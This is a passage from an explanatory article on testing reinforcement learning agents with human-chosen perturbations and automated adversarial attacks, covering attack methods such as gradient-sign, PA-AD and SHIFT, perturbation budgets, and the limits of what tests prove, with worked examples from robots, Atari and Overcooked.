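# Human-generated perturbations and automated adversarial attacks as tests of reinforcement learning agents

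## What is perturbed, and who chooses the perturbation

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score for what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher next time. Engineers use the method for game-playing programs, driving systems and walking robots. An agent that scores very well in training can still fail when something around it changes, so developers test agents with deliberate disturbances, called perturbations. People choose some perturbations, such as shoving a robot or recolouring the objects in a video game. Others come from an algorithm that searches for whatever makes the agent fail.

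### The basic terms, for a walking robot

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes a simple case that illustrates the basic terms, in which a simulated four-legged robot is commanded to walk forward over flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. The state is the complete condition of the robot and its surroundings at one instant, including things no sensor measures, such as how slippery the floor is. The observation is the part that reaches the controller, here a list of 48 numbers giving the command, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the body's velocity, and the position, speed and previous target of each of twelve joints. The action is a new set of joint targets, which a simpler motor controller then tracks. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, here a small neural network.

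After each action the environment moves to a new state. During training the agent also receives a reward, a single number that is higher when, for example, the robot's speed matches the command. One run, from the start to a fall or a time limit, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return, which is the average return over many episodes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the same definitions in general form. The agent under test is the trained policy with its weights frozen, so any weakness that a test exposes was there before the test.

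### Where a disturbance can enter

At each step, the agent receives an observation of the state and chooses an action, and the environment moves to its next state. A perturbation can enter at any point in this loop. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around the loop. One "disruptor" replaces the true state with a false one before it reaches the policy, another alters the chosen action before it is executed, and another alters the environment. For the walking robot, a false observation might misstate its tilt by a few degrees, and an altered action might stop a knee short of its target.

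Commands reach the policy through the same list of numbers as sensor readings, but they are a separate kind of perturbation. Unlike a sensor error, which gives the policy wrong information about the world, a sudden command to swerve left gives it correct information about what the operator wants, yet can still make the robot fall. Shi and colleagues therefore treat hazardous commands as a source of failure alongside sensor noise and external forces.

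A tester can apply physical forces directly to the body, such as a push on the trunk or smaller forces on the feet that simulate stumbling and slipping. They can also change the physics as a whole. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which robot hands play the piano, varies gravity, the friction between fingertip and key, and the initial pose of each hand. Schott and colleagues explain that a false observation leaves the true state unchanged and does damage only if it changes the agent's decision, whereas a change to the dynamics affects everything that follows, whatever the agent decides. For example, a hard enough push will topple a robot even if all its decisions were right.

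Perturbations can also enter through the starting state, as with the initial hand pose. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) define a test case as an initial configuration of the environment and change nothing after the agent's first action, which keeps the scenario authentic. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) configure the driving simulator CARLA with 66 numbers that fix the route, the weather, the car's initial state and the positions of other vehicles.

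Testers can also change the rules. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) do this to Atari games by overwriting the game's memory as it runs, so that cars in a road-crossing game stand still, enemies disappear, or objects change colour. Rule changes can alter much more in a game than for the walking robot, where the rules are mostly physics and changing them hardly differs from changing the friction.

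Finally, another player may share the environment. This player cannot directly alter the agent's sensors or motors, so it can affect the agent only through its own behaviour. For example, Gu and colleagues include a task in which a second robot arm gets in the way of the first.

*Robust Gymnasium* and *OmniPiano* also allow perturbations of the reward. These matter while an agent is learning, but once its weights are frozen the reward cannot affect its behaviour, so Schott and colleagues leave reward perturbations out of their survey.

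### Who selects it

A sideways push of 100 newtons on a robot's trunk can come from a random-number generator, a trained attacking program or a person with a joystick. The physics is the same in each case, but the direction and timing of the push are chosen differently. How the push is chosen is a separate question from where it enters, though the literature often conflates the two. Gu and colleagues do separate the point of entry from what they call the mode of disturbance (random, adversarial, a shift in the robot's own dynamics, or external), but they list human intervention under external disturbance, next to wind and friction, instead of giving it its own category.

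Setting the selector against the moment of the disturbance gives a fuller map.

| | A person chooses | An algorithm searches for failure | Standard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | Task variation, such as stopped cars | Search over environments and starting states | Configurations drawn at random |
| During the episode | Live shoves, kicks, joystick input | Computed or learned attack | Random pushes on a fixed schedule |
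| Through another player | Human opponent | Adversarial policy | Scripted opponent |

A person who designs a task variation does so in advance and may never watch the agent fail. Automated methods search over configurations. In the approach that *DreamTest* (2026) builds on, a model trained to predict failures scores candidate configurations, and a genetic algorithm or hill-climbing routine looks for those with high scores.

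Roboticists have long tested robots informally by disturbing them in real time. *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) lists pushing by hand, kicking, dragging with ropes, poking with hockey sticks and throwing yoga balls. In automated attacks, an algorithm either calculates each perturbation afresh or trains a policy to produce perturbations. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to make the agent fail is called a learned adversary.

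"Adversarial policy" has a broad and a narrow meaning. Schott and colleagues apply the term to any attacker that learns a strategy, including one that rewrites the agent's observations. In the narrower sense, an adversarial policy is a learned adversary that acts as another player and cannot edit the agent's inputs. The narrower sense is more useful for comparison with human opponents because they work under the same restriction.

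Standard tests do not adapt to the agent. Shi and colleagues use four of them on the walking robot: a random constant push, random pushes every two seconds, pushes of maximum force in random directions every two seconds, and a single random impact lasting 0.2 seconds. Weng and colleagues argue that a standard test should work with many kinds of robot, be closely repeatable, and be fair, meaning that the robot or controller does not influence the impact. Kicks and yoga balls rarely meet these conditions, and Weng and colleagues propose a ram driven by compressed air. A learned adversary does not meet the fairness condition, by design, because its training fits it to one controller.

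There is no agreed definition of "human-generated perturbation", and the phrase covers practices with little in common beyond a person's involvement. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, reviewed several hundred papers and call even the broader concept of robustness "ill-defined". They divide the field into robustness against adversarial perturbations, which are imperceptible and calculated to cause error, and robustness against natural ones, such as camera noise in poor light. Kicking a robot fits neither description well. A workable criterion is to call a perturbation human-generated if a person picked the particular one that the agent met. People also write search algorithms and set their limits, but that does not make the output human-generated. Some cases are mixed, such as when a person marks out the difficult region and an algorithm picks the points inside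 it.

### Perturbation budget and access

A test needs a perturbation budget, a limit on how large, fast or frequent the perturbations may be. Without one, a tester could knock over any robot with enough force and learn nothing. Shi and colleagues give the example of applying 10,000 newtons to a 50-kilogram machine. For observations, the limit is usually written as ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, meaning that the distance between the true observation x and the altered one x′ may not exceed ε. Which changes this allows depends on how distance is measured. Common measures are the largest change to any single number in the observation, the ordinary straight-line distance, and the count of numbers changed.

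For a more capable walking controller, Shi and colleagues based the perturbation limits on field experience. Tilt errors stay within 3 degrees, about the peak error of the robot's real estimator on flat indoor ground. Forces on the feet stay within 15 newtons, and no perturbation may change by more than a tenth of its maximum in one 0.02-second time step. This limit on the rate of change matters when comparing human and automated attacks, because a person using a joystick cannot reverse direction fifty times a second.

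Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) complain in *RoAd-RL* that perturbation budgets vary so much between studies that the results are hard to compare. Their software runs each attack at several values of ε. The search itself also has a budget. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, count it in episodes, but minutes are the natural unit for a human tester. If two testers have the same force limit but very different amounts of practice, their tests are not equivalent.

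The other condition to fix is the attacker's access to the agent. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can calculate which small change to the input would shift the action most. With black-box access, the attacker can only run the agent, vary the conditions it faces and observe its behavior. A person with a joystick and a screen has black-box access, as a learned adversary usually does. An attacker may also have no access to the weights and no way to query the agent. A person can still design a task variation from knowledge of the game alone, and an algorithm can attack a substitute agent to produce an attack that may also work on the target. Zolfagharian and colleagues add an intermediate level, "data-box" access, in which the tester has the agent's training data but not its internals.

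### Valid tests

A test is valid only if the task can still be done, because failure at an impossible task is not evidence about the agent. Nobody can tell by inspection whether a task is still possible in a complicated simulator, but researchers have found several indirect checks.

Kang and colleagues run a second, independently trained policy on the same configuration and count the failure only if that policy succeeds. This check is conservative because it discards every configuration that defeats both policies, including some that a better policy might have managed. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) trains the agent further on the configurations where it failed. If the agent then succeeds, a winning sequence of actions must exist, but continued failure would not settle whether one does. For their altered games, Blüml and colleagues compare people's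 scores on the original and on the variation. If people score as well on the variation, the change has not made the game harder, at least for people. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead includes a parameter in the attack that limits its strength so that the task stays solvable.

An error in a tilt reading does not change how hard the physical task is, but if the readings are false enough, no policy could do it. The validity of a test that falsifies observations therefore depends mostly on the budget, which limits how false the readings can be.

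### Why average return hides the worst case

Suppose a robot earns a return of 100 for completing a walk and 0 for falling. If it falls once in a thousand episodes, its average return is 99.9. A robot that never falls but always walks slightly too slowly may well score lower.

Ordinary testing also needs many episodes to detect rare failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out that being confident that the failure rate is below ε takes at least 1/ε episodes. An agent that fails with probability ε survives n independent episodes with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. At n = 1/ε this is still about 37%, so that many clean episodes are only weak evidence of a lower failure rate, and it takes roughly 3/ε to bring the probability down to 5%. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless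 miles. The company would need at least that many miles of random testing before it could trust the car.

Running more episodes does not help if the reward measures the wrong thing. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe a driverless car that earns a higher reward by ignoring stop signs and arriving sooner. A reward can also be too coarse. Lin and colleagues note that every successful run in Cart Pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, earns the same score, so the score cannot distinguish a comfortable success from a near miss.

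Let J(π, δ) be the expected return of policy π under perturbation δ, and let Δ be the set of perturbations within the budget. A standard test estimates the average of J over randomly drawn δ. A person or program searching for failures tries to find the minimum of J over Δ. Neither is guaranteed to find it, so the lowest return found is only an upper bound on the true minimum, and a failed search is weak evidence of safety. Some measures fall between the average and the minimum. Alongside the mean, Mohan and colleagues report the return at the worst percentiles and the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst fraction of episodes.

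Training methods differ in the same way. Domain randomization randomly varies properties such as friction, mass and sensor noise during training, so that the policy learns to tolerate variation. A standard test that draws from the same ranges largely repeats the training. Adversarial training instead trains or fine-tunes the agent on attacks found against it, aiming for the policy with the highest minimum of J over Δ. Schott and colleagues warn that if Δ is extremely large, the policy ends up giving every action equal probability, because no behaviour suits every conceivable environment. Shi and colleagues mix attacked episodes with ordinary randomized ones during fine-tuning, since too many attacks can make a robot over-cautious.

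## How automated attacks on observations and actions work

Training a neural network uses the gradient, which measures how the network's output would change if each weight changed slightly. A white-box attacker instead holds the weights fixed and calculates how the output would change if each number in the observation changed slightly, and the simplest automated attacks require little more than this calculation.

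### The gradient-sign attack

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, were the first to attack a trained reinforcement learning agent this way, with a method borrowed from image classification. The altered observation is

s′ = s + ε · sign(∇J)

To compute the perturbation, the attacker feeds the true observation s to the policy and notes which action gets the highest probability. J is the negative logarithm of that probability, so J rises as the action becomes less likely. The gradient ∇J has one number per pixel, positive if brightening the pixel would raise J and negative if it would lower J. The attacker uses only the sign of each number, brightening the pixel by ε if it is positive and darkening it by ε if it is negative. The resulting image lowers the probability of the action the policy originally ranked highest. The method assumes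 that this action was a good one, which is reasonable for a well-trained agent.

Only the signs matter because the budget here limits the change to each pixel separately, so the attacker gains nothing by changing any pixel by less than the maximum. This is provably the best attack on a linear policy, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The attack relies on neural networks often being close to linear over fairly wide ranges of input.

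Suppose a linear policy steers left or right based on an image with 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Its decision score is the weighted sum of these brightnesses, and it steers left if the score is above zero. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The current image scores 0.5, so the policy steers left.

The attacker may change each pixel by 0.01, a hundredth of the brightness range. Darkening every pixel that has a positive weight and brightening every pixel that has a negative one lowers the score by

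10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

The score drops to −0.5 and the policy goes right. Now suppose a coin toss decides the direction of each change. The changes are as large as before, but most of them cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of pixels:

√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01

The score stays very close to 0.5. To shift the score by 1.0 routinely, random noise would have to change each pixel by 1.0, the difference between black and white.

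A person editing pixels by hand would do about as well as flipping a coin for each sign. There are 2 to the power of 10,000 ways to assign the signs, and changing one pixel moves the score by 0.0001. That almost never alters the action, so someone who sees only what the agent does would get no hint that an edit had helped. The automated attack's advantage over random signs depends on the size of the observation. With equal weights, the advantage is the square root of the number of inputs, so it is 100 for this image but only about 7 for the 48 numbers that the walking robot's policy receives.

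Huang and colleagues tested the attack on agents they had trained with three algorithms to play four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). In many cases ε = 0.001 was enough to cut the agent's return by half or more. A change that small is lost when the image is saved in the usual format with 256 brightness levels, so an attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software, after any ordinary camera had captured the image. Agents trained as deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action and take the highest, were more vulnerable than the others.

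Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the total change to the image and letting the attacker distribute it anywhere. In the example above, a total of 100 would let the attacker turn 100 pixels from black to white. With equal weights, that shifts the score by the same 1.0, but when the weights differ, the attacker can shift it more by changing only the most influential pixels. They found this version the most damaging for a given ε. In Pong, the best such perturbation drew a false ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real one. A person could easily have thought of the false ball, but not of the noise.

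Attacks computed on one agent also worked on others. Huang and colleagues trained several agents for the same game, calculated the perturbation from one and applied it to another. The damage was smaller than with full access to the target, and smaller still when the target had been trained with a different algorithm, but it remained considerable in most games.

### Repeated steps and precomputed noise

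One gradient step is a crude approximation, so a common refinement, projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each. Another variant, the saliency-map attack, changes only the few inputs with the most influence. The RoAd-RL benchmark of Mohan and colleagues includes both, along with the single-step attack. They ran six agents against each attack, with and without defences, at values of ε from 0 to 0.05, totalling 115,200 episodes. To compute the score, they divide the area under the curve of return against ε by the same area without an attack, so 1.0 means no loss.

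The refined, ten-step attack was not always stronger than the single-step one. In LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft using eight numbers about its position and motion, ten-step attacks brought one agent down to 0.590, while the single-step attack left it at 0.967. Against a deep Q-network in the same game, the single-step attack did slightly more damage, 0.793 against 0.848. Both attacks are designed to raise the loss J at the current moment rather than to lower the return for the whole episode, so an attack that raises J more can still do less harm.

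Gradient attacks can also be too slow, because the game or robot keeps running while the attacker calculates. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this delay by computing one noise pattern in advance and adding it to every frame. The attacker records an episode, copies the agent's network, keeps the frames where the choice of action matters most, and adjusts the pattern until it changes the agent's choice on enough of them. Applying the pattern takes 0.027 milliseconds on average, compared with 1.8 for earlier attacks and 0.6 for the agent's own response. At ε = 0.01, the pattern removed up to 100% of the return in Breakout, Freeway and Pong. Because one pattern works across a whole game, the weakness cannot be limited to a few frames.

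### The optimal observation attacker

None of these attacks plans ahead. Suppose a robot walks along a path with a puddle beside it and a cliff further on. An attack that only makes the current best action less likely may put the robot in the puddle. An attacker that plans ahead might leave the robot alone for several steps, or even let it collect some reward, if that brings it to the cliff. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls attacks that don't plan ahead myopic and defines the strongest attacker that a given budget allows.

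The attacker is a function ν that replaces each true state s with a false one, ν(s), no further than ε from s. At time t,

- the agent sees ν(sₜ) and draws its action aₜ from π(· | ν(sₜ));
- the environment pays the reward R(sₜ, aₜ) and moves to a new state drawn from P(· | sₜ, aₜ).

The reward and the next state still depend on the true state sₜ. The optimal attacker ν* gives the lowest expected return from every starting state, and such an attacker always exists.

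Finding it is a reinforcement learning problem. The agent's weights are frozen, so from the attacker's position the agent is just one more part of the environment. The attacker sees a state, takes an action by choosing a false observation, and receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed. If it presents s̃ in state s, the probability of reaching s′ next is

Σₐ π(a | s̃) P(s′ | s, a)

which is an ordinary transition rule, with the agent's policy folded into it. Any standard training algorithm can then look for the best attacker. The same construction underlies adversarial policies, where the attacker's actions are another player's moves, and the learned adversaries that push walking robots.

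Sun and colleagues credit this approach to Zhang and colleagues and call the resulting attack SA-RL. It needs only black-box access, but it is difficult when the attacker has many values to choose. In an Atari game, the attacker's "action" is a complete image, so even a single frame of 84 by 84 pixels requires choosing 7,056 numbers at every step by trial and error.

### The director and the actor

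A false observation does harm only through the action it leads to, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions. Sun and colleagues use this in their attack, PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), which splits the attacker into two parts. The director is a learned policy that takes the true state as input and outputs the direction in which to push the agent's choice of action. The actor is a fixed calculation that finds a false observation to produce that push. Only the director needs training by trial and error, and it works with actions instead of pixels.

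If the agent always takes its top-rated action, the director simply names the action it wants. The actor then searches within the budget for the observation that maximizes

π(target | s̃) − max π(other action | s̃)

so that the target beats its closest rival by as much as possible. If the agent picks actions at random according to its probabilities, the director gives a direction instead, for example "less braking, more acceleration". The actor moves the probabilities as far in that direction as the budget permits. After the agent has acted, the director receives the negative of the agent's reward and adjusts.

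The director chooses only the direction, never the distance. Sun and colleagues prove that this restriction does not weaken the best possible attack, because an optimal attacker always exists among those that push as far as they can. If the director and actor both solved their problems perfectly, together they would therefore be an optimal attacker, but in practice both are approximate. The actor also needs the agent's gradient, so PA-AD requires white-box access.

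The average returns below come from their experiments. In the Atari games, the myopic attack makes the best action less likely, as in Huang and colleagues' work. For the simulated robots, it changes the agent's action probabilities as much as possible.

| Task and ε | No attack | Random noise | Myopic attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing, 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 94 | 19 |
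| Freeway, 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| HalfCheetah robot, 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant robot, 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 | −2,580 |

In Pong, changes of one part in 5,000 per pixel take the agent from winning every point to losing every point, while random noise of the same size has no effect. SA-RL is optimal in theory, but it did almost nothing in the Atari games because it had not learned a good strategy in the same number of training steps as PA-AD. It worked well on the robots, whose observations have between 11 and 111 numbers, and it beat PA-AD in HalfCheetah. Testing the Boxing agent with SA-RL alone would have made it seem close to invulnerable.

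### Attacks on actions

An attacker can also leave the observation alone and interfere with what the agent does. There are two standard models, each with a parameter α between 0 and 1 that serves as the budget. Let a be the agent's action and b the adversary's. In the probabilistic model the environment executes b with probability α and a otherwise. In the mixing model it always executes the blend

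(1 − α)a + αb

Suppose α is 0.1, a robot's policy sets a knee target of 0.5 radians, and the adversary wants −0.5. The mixing model sets the target to 0.4 at every step. The probabilistic model uses 0.5 most of the time and −0.5 about one step in ten. Both average 0.4, but mixing resembles a weak or badly calibrated motor, while the probabilistic model resembles a motor that occasionally jerks the wrong way. Mixing makes sense only for actions on a continuous scale. Game actions such as "jump" and "fire" can't be blended, so tests of game-playing agents use the probabilistic model or some schedule of alternating control.

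Action attacks test a different weakness from observation attacks. An attacker who falsifies observations can only cause actions that the policy would choose for some permitted input, so the damage depends on how easily small errors change the policy's actions. An attacker who changes the actions directly is not limited in this way. For example, a driving policy that is unaffected by small input errors could still fail if it drives so close to a wall that one wrong turn of the wheel causes a crash.

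Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tested driving agents in the racing simulator TORCS. For every ten steps that the agent drove, an adversary drove one, choosing from the same nine combinations of steering and acceleration. The adversary was trained on the negative of the agent's reward. For comparison, they also tested the agents with random actions at the same rate. They scored the agents by the average penalty per episode for getting stuck or damaging the car, where zero was the best possible score.

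A standard deep Q-network scored −0.8 undisturbed, −3.0 with random actions and −4.0 with the adversary, so random interference was enough to expose its weakness. A second agent, trained with random interference and a preference for low-risk actions, would have passed a standard test. It scored −0.09 undisturbed and −0.4 with random actions, but −2.0 with the adversary. A third agent, with the same preference but trained against an adversary, scored −0.1 under both kinds of interference. Because it had trained against that kind of opponent, the result shows little about how it would handle other kinds.

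Pan and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of deliberate steps needed to cause a crash. The adversary steers towards the wall each time it gets control, while random actions steer one way and then the other. As in the pixel example, random pushes tend to cancel out and deliberate ones add up, but here they do so over time instead of across an image. A human driver who controlled the same one step in ten could find this strategy without any mathematics.

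### Attacks on the starting state

Some recent attacks use changes that a person could also make. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) attack agents that play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and serve soup. One agent controls both cooks. The attacker may make up to three changes before the game begins and none after it starts. Each change puts an onion or a dish on an empty counter, or puts onions in an empty pot. All of these situations could arise in normal play.

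Playing a full set of games for every possible arrangement would take too long, so the attack uses an estimate. The attacker first records the agent playing from the normal start. For each possible change, the attacker then uses the gradient to estimate how much less likely the agent would be to take its recorded actions if the extra object had been there throughout. The attacker discards changes that often occurred in the recordings, since the agent is used to them, and combines the remaining changes that have the largest estimated effects. The estimate ignores knock-on effects, such as a cook picking up the extra onion.

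On a layout called Cross, agents trained by playing with copies of themselves averaged 399.5 points from the normal start, 36.1 with random changes, and 5.0 with the attacker's changes. On an easier layout, agents whose earlier training had included a variety of partners averaged 365.6 from the normal start, 234.7 with random changes, and 121.3 with the attacker's.

On Cross, random placement accounts for over 90% of the damage. In Pong, by contrast, random noise had no effect, so all the damage came from the attack. A few misplaced onions were so far from anything in these agents' training that nearly any arrangement disrupted their play. A person who put a dish on a counter to see what happened would have found the problem in minutes. Wang and Liu report the same comparison for agents trained with RADIAL, a method for making agents resist small changes in their inputs. On Cross, these agents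 averaged 47.9 with random changes and 51.1 with the attacker's, so in that case the gradient estimate was no better than chance.

The task was still possible in these tests. Wang and Liu retrained agents on a mix of normal and altered starts, then attacked them again with up to three changes. The retrained agents averaged around 200 points on Cross under attack, which they could not have done if the extra objects had prevented cooking.

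### Attacks that change what an image shows

Pixel noise leaves the content of an image intact. A pedestrian in the image is still there under the noise, so a defence that removes the noise can restore the agent's performance. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that this is why some recent defences appear so effective. Their attack, SHIFT, changes the content of the image, for example by removing the pedestrian.

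SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts from random noise and turns it into a picture over many small steps. The attacker first trains the generator on ordinary play, so that it can produce a plausible next frame from the last four frames and actions. During the attack, two further influences act on each step of the generation:

- The first uses the agent's value function, an estimate of how much return each action will bring. It steers the picture towards one that would lead the agent to choose an action with low value in the true state.
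- The second uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images. Having seen only normal frames, it rebuilds strange ones badly, so the attacker can steer the picture towards those it rebuilds well.

SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each false frame from the true history, which keeps it close to the real scene. SHIFT-I generates each one from the false frames the agent has already seen, which builds up an imaginary sequence of events. In a driving simulator, SHIFT-O erased pedestrians and bicycles from a crossing, while SHIFT-I showed the car already past a crossing it had not yet reached.

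The comparison with pixel attacks is clearest in Freeway, a road-crossing game in which an undisturbed agent scores about 34. As a defence, the attacked agent used its own diffusion model to clean up each frame. Pixel attacks that changed each pixel by up to 15/255, about 6% of the brightness range, lowered its score to roughly 29, and PA-AD did no better than the simpler methods. SHIFT-O lowered the score to 21.8 and SHIFT-I to 10.6. SHIFT-I changed the agent's action in 51% of steps, compared with 10% for PA-AD, although the autoencoder rated the SHIFT frames as far more normal.

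Sun, Liu and colleagues also limited SHIFT to a quarter of the time steps, chosen for the large difference between the best and worst action. SHIFT-I then reduced the Freeway agent's score to 7.4, slightly lower than when it attacked at every step. However, the limit applies only to steering the agent towards bad actions. Between attacks, SHIFT-I still produces imaginary frames to keep the sequence consistent, so the agent does not see the real road.

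These results need careful interpretation because an attack can cause failures that no policy relying on the altered observations alone could avoid. If the camera shows an empty crossing, and has for the last several frames, driving on is the right response to the evidence. SHIFT can create such situations because it drops the usual limit on how much the false image can differ from the true one and requires only that the false image be plausible. These failures show how much the system depends on accurate camera images. The Pong result is different because a person looking at the altered frames would play exactly as before.

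### How much depends on the attacker's own training

Training a learned attacker can go wrong. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) report that learned attacks are sensitive to their hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that the experimenter fixes before training. So they trained 2,328 attackers, each with different settings, for each combination of training method and environment. Of these, 1,296 used PA-AD, 600 used SA-RL, and 432 used Robust SARSA, which learns to estimate the value of the agent's actions and then uses gradients to push the agent towards bad ones. Earlier studies had used 30, 50 or 216 attackers.

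Even with that many attempts, no type of attack was strongest against every agent. PA-AD was strongest against one agent for a two-legged walking robot, which had an average return of 1,603 under PA-AD, 2,667 under Robust SARSA and 3,108 under SA-RL. SA-RL was strongest against an agent that controlled the HalfCheetah robot, which had an average return of 3,728 under SA-RL, 4,510 under PA-AD and 4,681 under Robust SARSA. A tester who used only one of the three attacks would have overrated at least one of these agents.

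The PA-AD experiments show most directly that a weak attacker can make an agent look robust. Sun, Zheng and colleagues took two agents for the Ant robot that other researchers had trained to withstand attacks on observations. The training seemed to have worked when the agents faced SA-RL, until then the strongest attack available, and kept returns of 2,511 and 3,765. Their returns fell to −1,296 and 220 under PA-AD with the same ε. Sun, Zheng and colleagues then trained an agent against PA-AD, and it kept a return of 2,986 under that attack, though adversarial training can have side effects.

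Thorough testing of this kind takes a lot of computation. Andam and colleagues needed about 1,382 hours of processor time to test one training method in one environment, and about 33,000 hours for all eight methods in three environments. Each attacker took only about 36 minutes, but testers have to train many because they don't know in advance which will work. They also have to start again for each new agent, because the attackers learn the weaknesses of one particular policy.

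### What a successful or failed attack proves

A successful attack puts a lower bound on the worst-case loss, the difference between the agent's normal return and the lowest return any attacker within the budget could force. The first of the two Ant agents had a normal return of 4,292. Attacking it with SA-RL showed that its worst-case loss was at least 1,781, and attacking the same agent with PA-AD raised this lower bound to 5,588.

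The bound holds for the tested budget and for larger budgets of the same kind, apart from sampling error from averaging over a limited number of episodes. It doesn't show how often the failure would occur without an attacker. The worked example suggests that the noise pattern that makes the Pong agent lose every point would practically never arise by accident, whereas the Overcooked agents failed under changes that could easily happen in a kitchen.

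A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. The attacker may not have learned its task, like SA-RL in Boxing, or it may have searched among the wrong kind of perturbations, like the pixel attacks on the defended Freeway agent. The measurement can also be uninformative. In the RoAd-RL results, one highway-driving agent scored exactly 1.000 under all three gradient attacks. It got the same score with every defence switched on, including two that distort observations so much that they wrecked other agents' performance. Mohan and colleagues treat the highway task as largely robust, but the agent may do nearly the same thing whatever it observes. It would then be immune to false observations but could still hit a car that behaved unusually.

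Only a different kind of calculation can put an upper bound on the loss. For a given ε, there are methods that compute a range guaranteed to contain the network's output for every permitted observation, without trying the observations one by one. From this a tester can limit D, the average amount by which an attacker could shift the agent's action probabilities. D runs from 0, for no change, to 1, for a completely different choice of actions. Andam and colleagues, correcting a constant in an earlier result, prove that

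worst-case loss ≤ 2 · Rmax · D / (1 − γ)²

where Rmax is the largest reward, positive or negative, that a single step can bring. They use the bound to train agents. As a guarantee it is very loose. No loss can exceed 2 · Rmax / (1 − γ) in any case, since discounted returns cannot be larger than Rmax / (1 − γ) in either direction. The formula therefore rules something out only when D is below 1 − γ. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, the attacker would have to be unable to shift the agent's action probabilities by more than 1% on average.

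## The arguments for and against tests designed by people

No one could have manually found the pixel noise that makes the Pong agent lose every point. The case for tests designed by people therefore depends on which failures people find, how soon they find them and what developers can do with the results. The five main arguments for these tests concern realism, meaning, knowledge, access and readability. The main argument against them is that people can try only a tiny share of the possible disturbances.

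### Realism

People tend to choose disturbances that happen in use, such as a shove or a misplaced dish, while an algorithm selects whatever lowers the agent's return. A failure found by a person is therefore more likely to be one that could happen in use, and so worth fixing.

Zolfagharian and colleagues object that attacks on an agent's states lead to situations that could not really occur. Similarly, Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, notes that other drivers can influence what a car's camera records but can't add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear. Robots also face human interference in use. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, cite earlier studies in which people, especially children, obstructed or even abused robots.

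The objection is that a programmer can confine an algorithm to realistic disturbances too. Gleave's learned adversary controls the body of a second simulated robot, so it can do only what that body can do. Uesato and colleagues restrict their search to the kinds of situation that the environment normally generates. In the parking task of *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, fixed rules keep other cars out of the target space and stop the agent's car from starting too close to parked ones.

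Such limits are easy to write for forces and positions but hard for the behaviour of other people. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) discusses this problem in the cooking game Overcooked. An adversary with full control of the agent's partner could make it stand at the serving point for the whole game, and then no agent could score. A more limited adversary might not behave like real partners. Someone who knows how people play therefore has to test the agent or set the algorithm's limits.

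Tests designed by people can also be unrealistic. Knott and colleagues deliberately played against their agents in ways that people rarely would. Even ordinary play before an agent's release doesn't fully represent later use, because people change their behaviour once they can work with the agent.

### Meaning

To find out why an agent acts as it does, a tester has to change only one feature of the task and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. People can choose suitable features because they understand what the objects in the task are. A test designed by a person can therefore check an explanation of the agent's behaviour, whereas a failure alone does not provide one.

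Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. They found that the explanations researchers drew from these maps were often subjective and impossible to refute. They propose treating each explanation as a hypothesis about what the agent would do if the game were different, and testing it. Suppose a map highlights the cars in a road-crossing game, and a researcher concludes that the agent watches for gaps in the traffic. Stopping the cars, as Blüml and colleagues did, tests that conclusion, because an agent that watched for gaps should have no trouble with stationary traffic.

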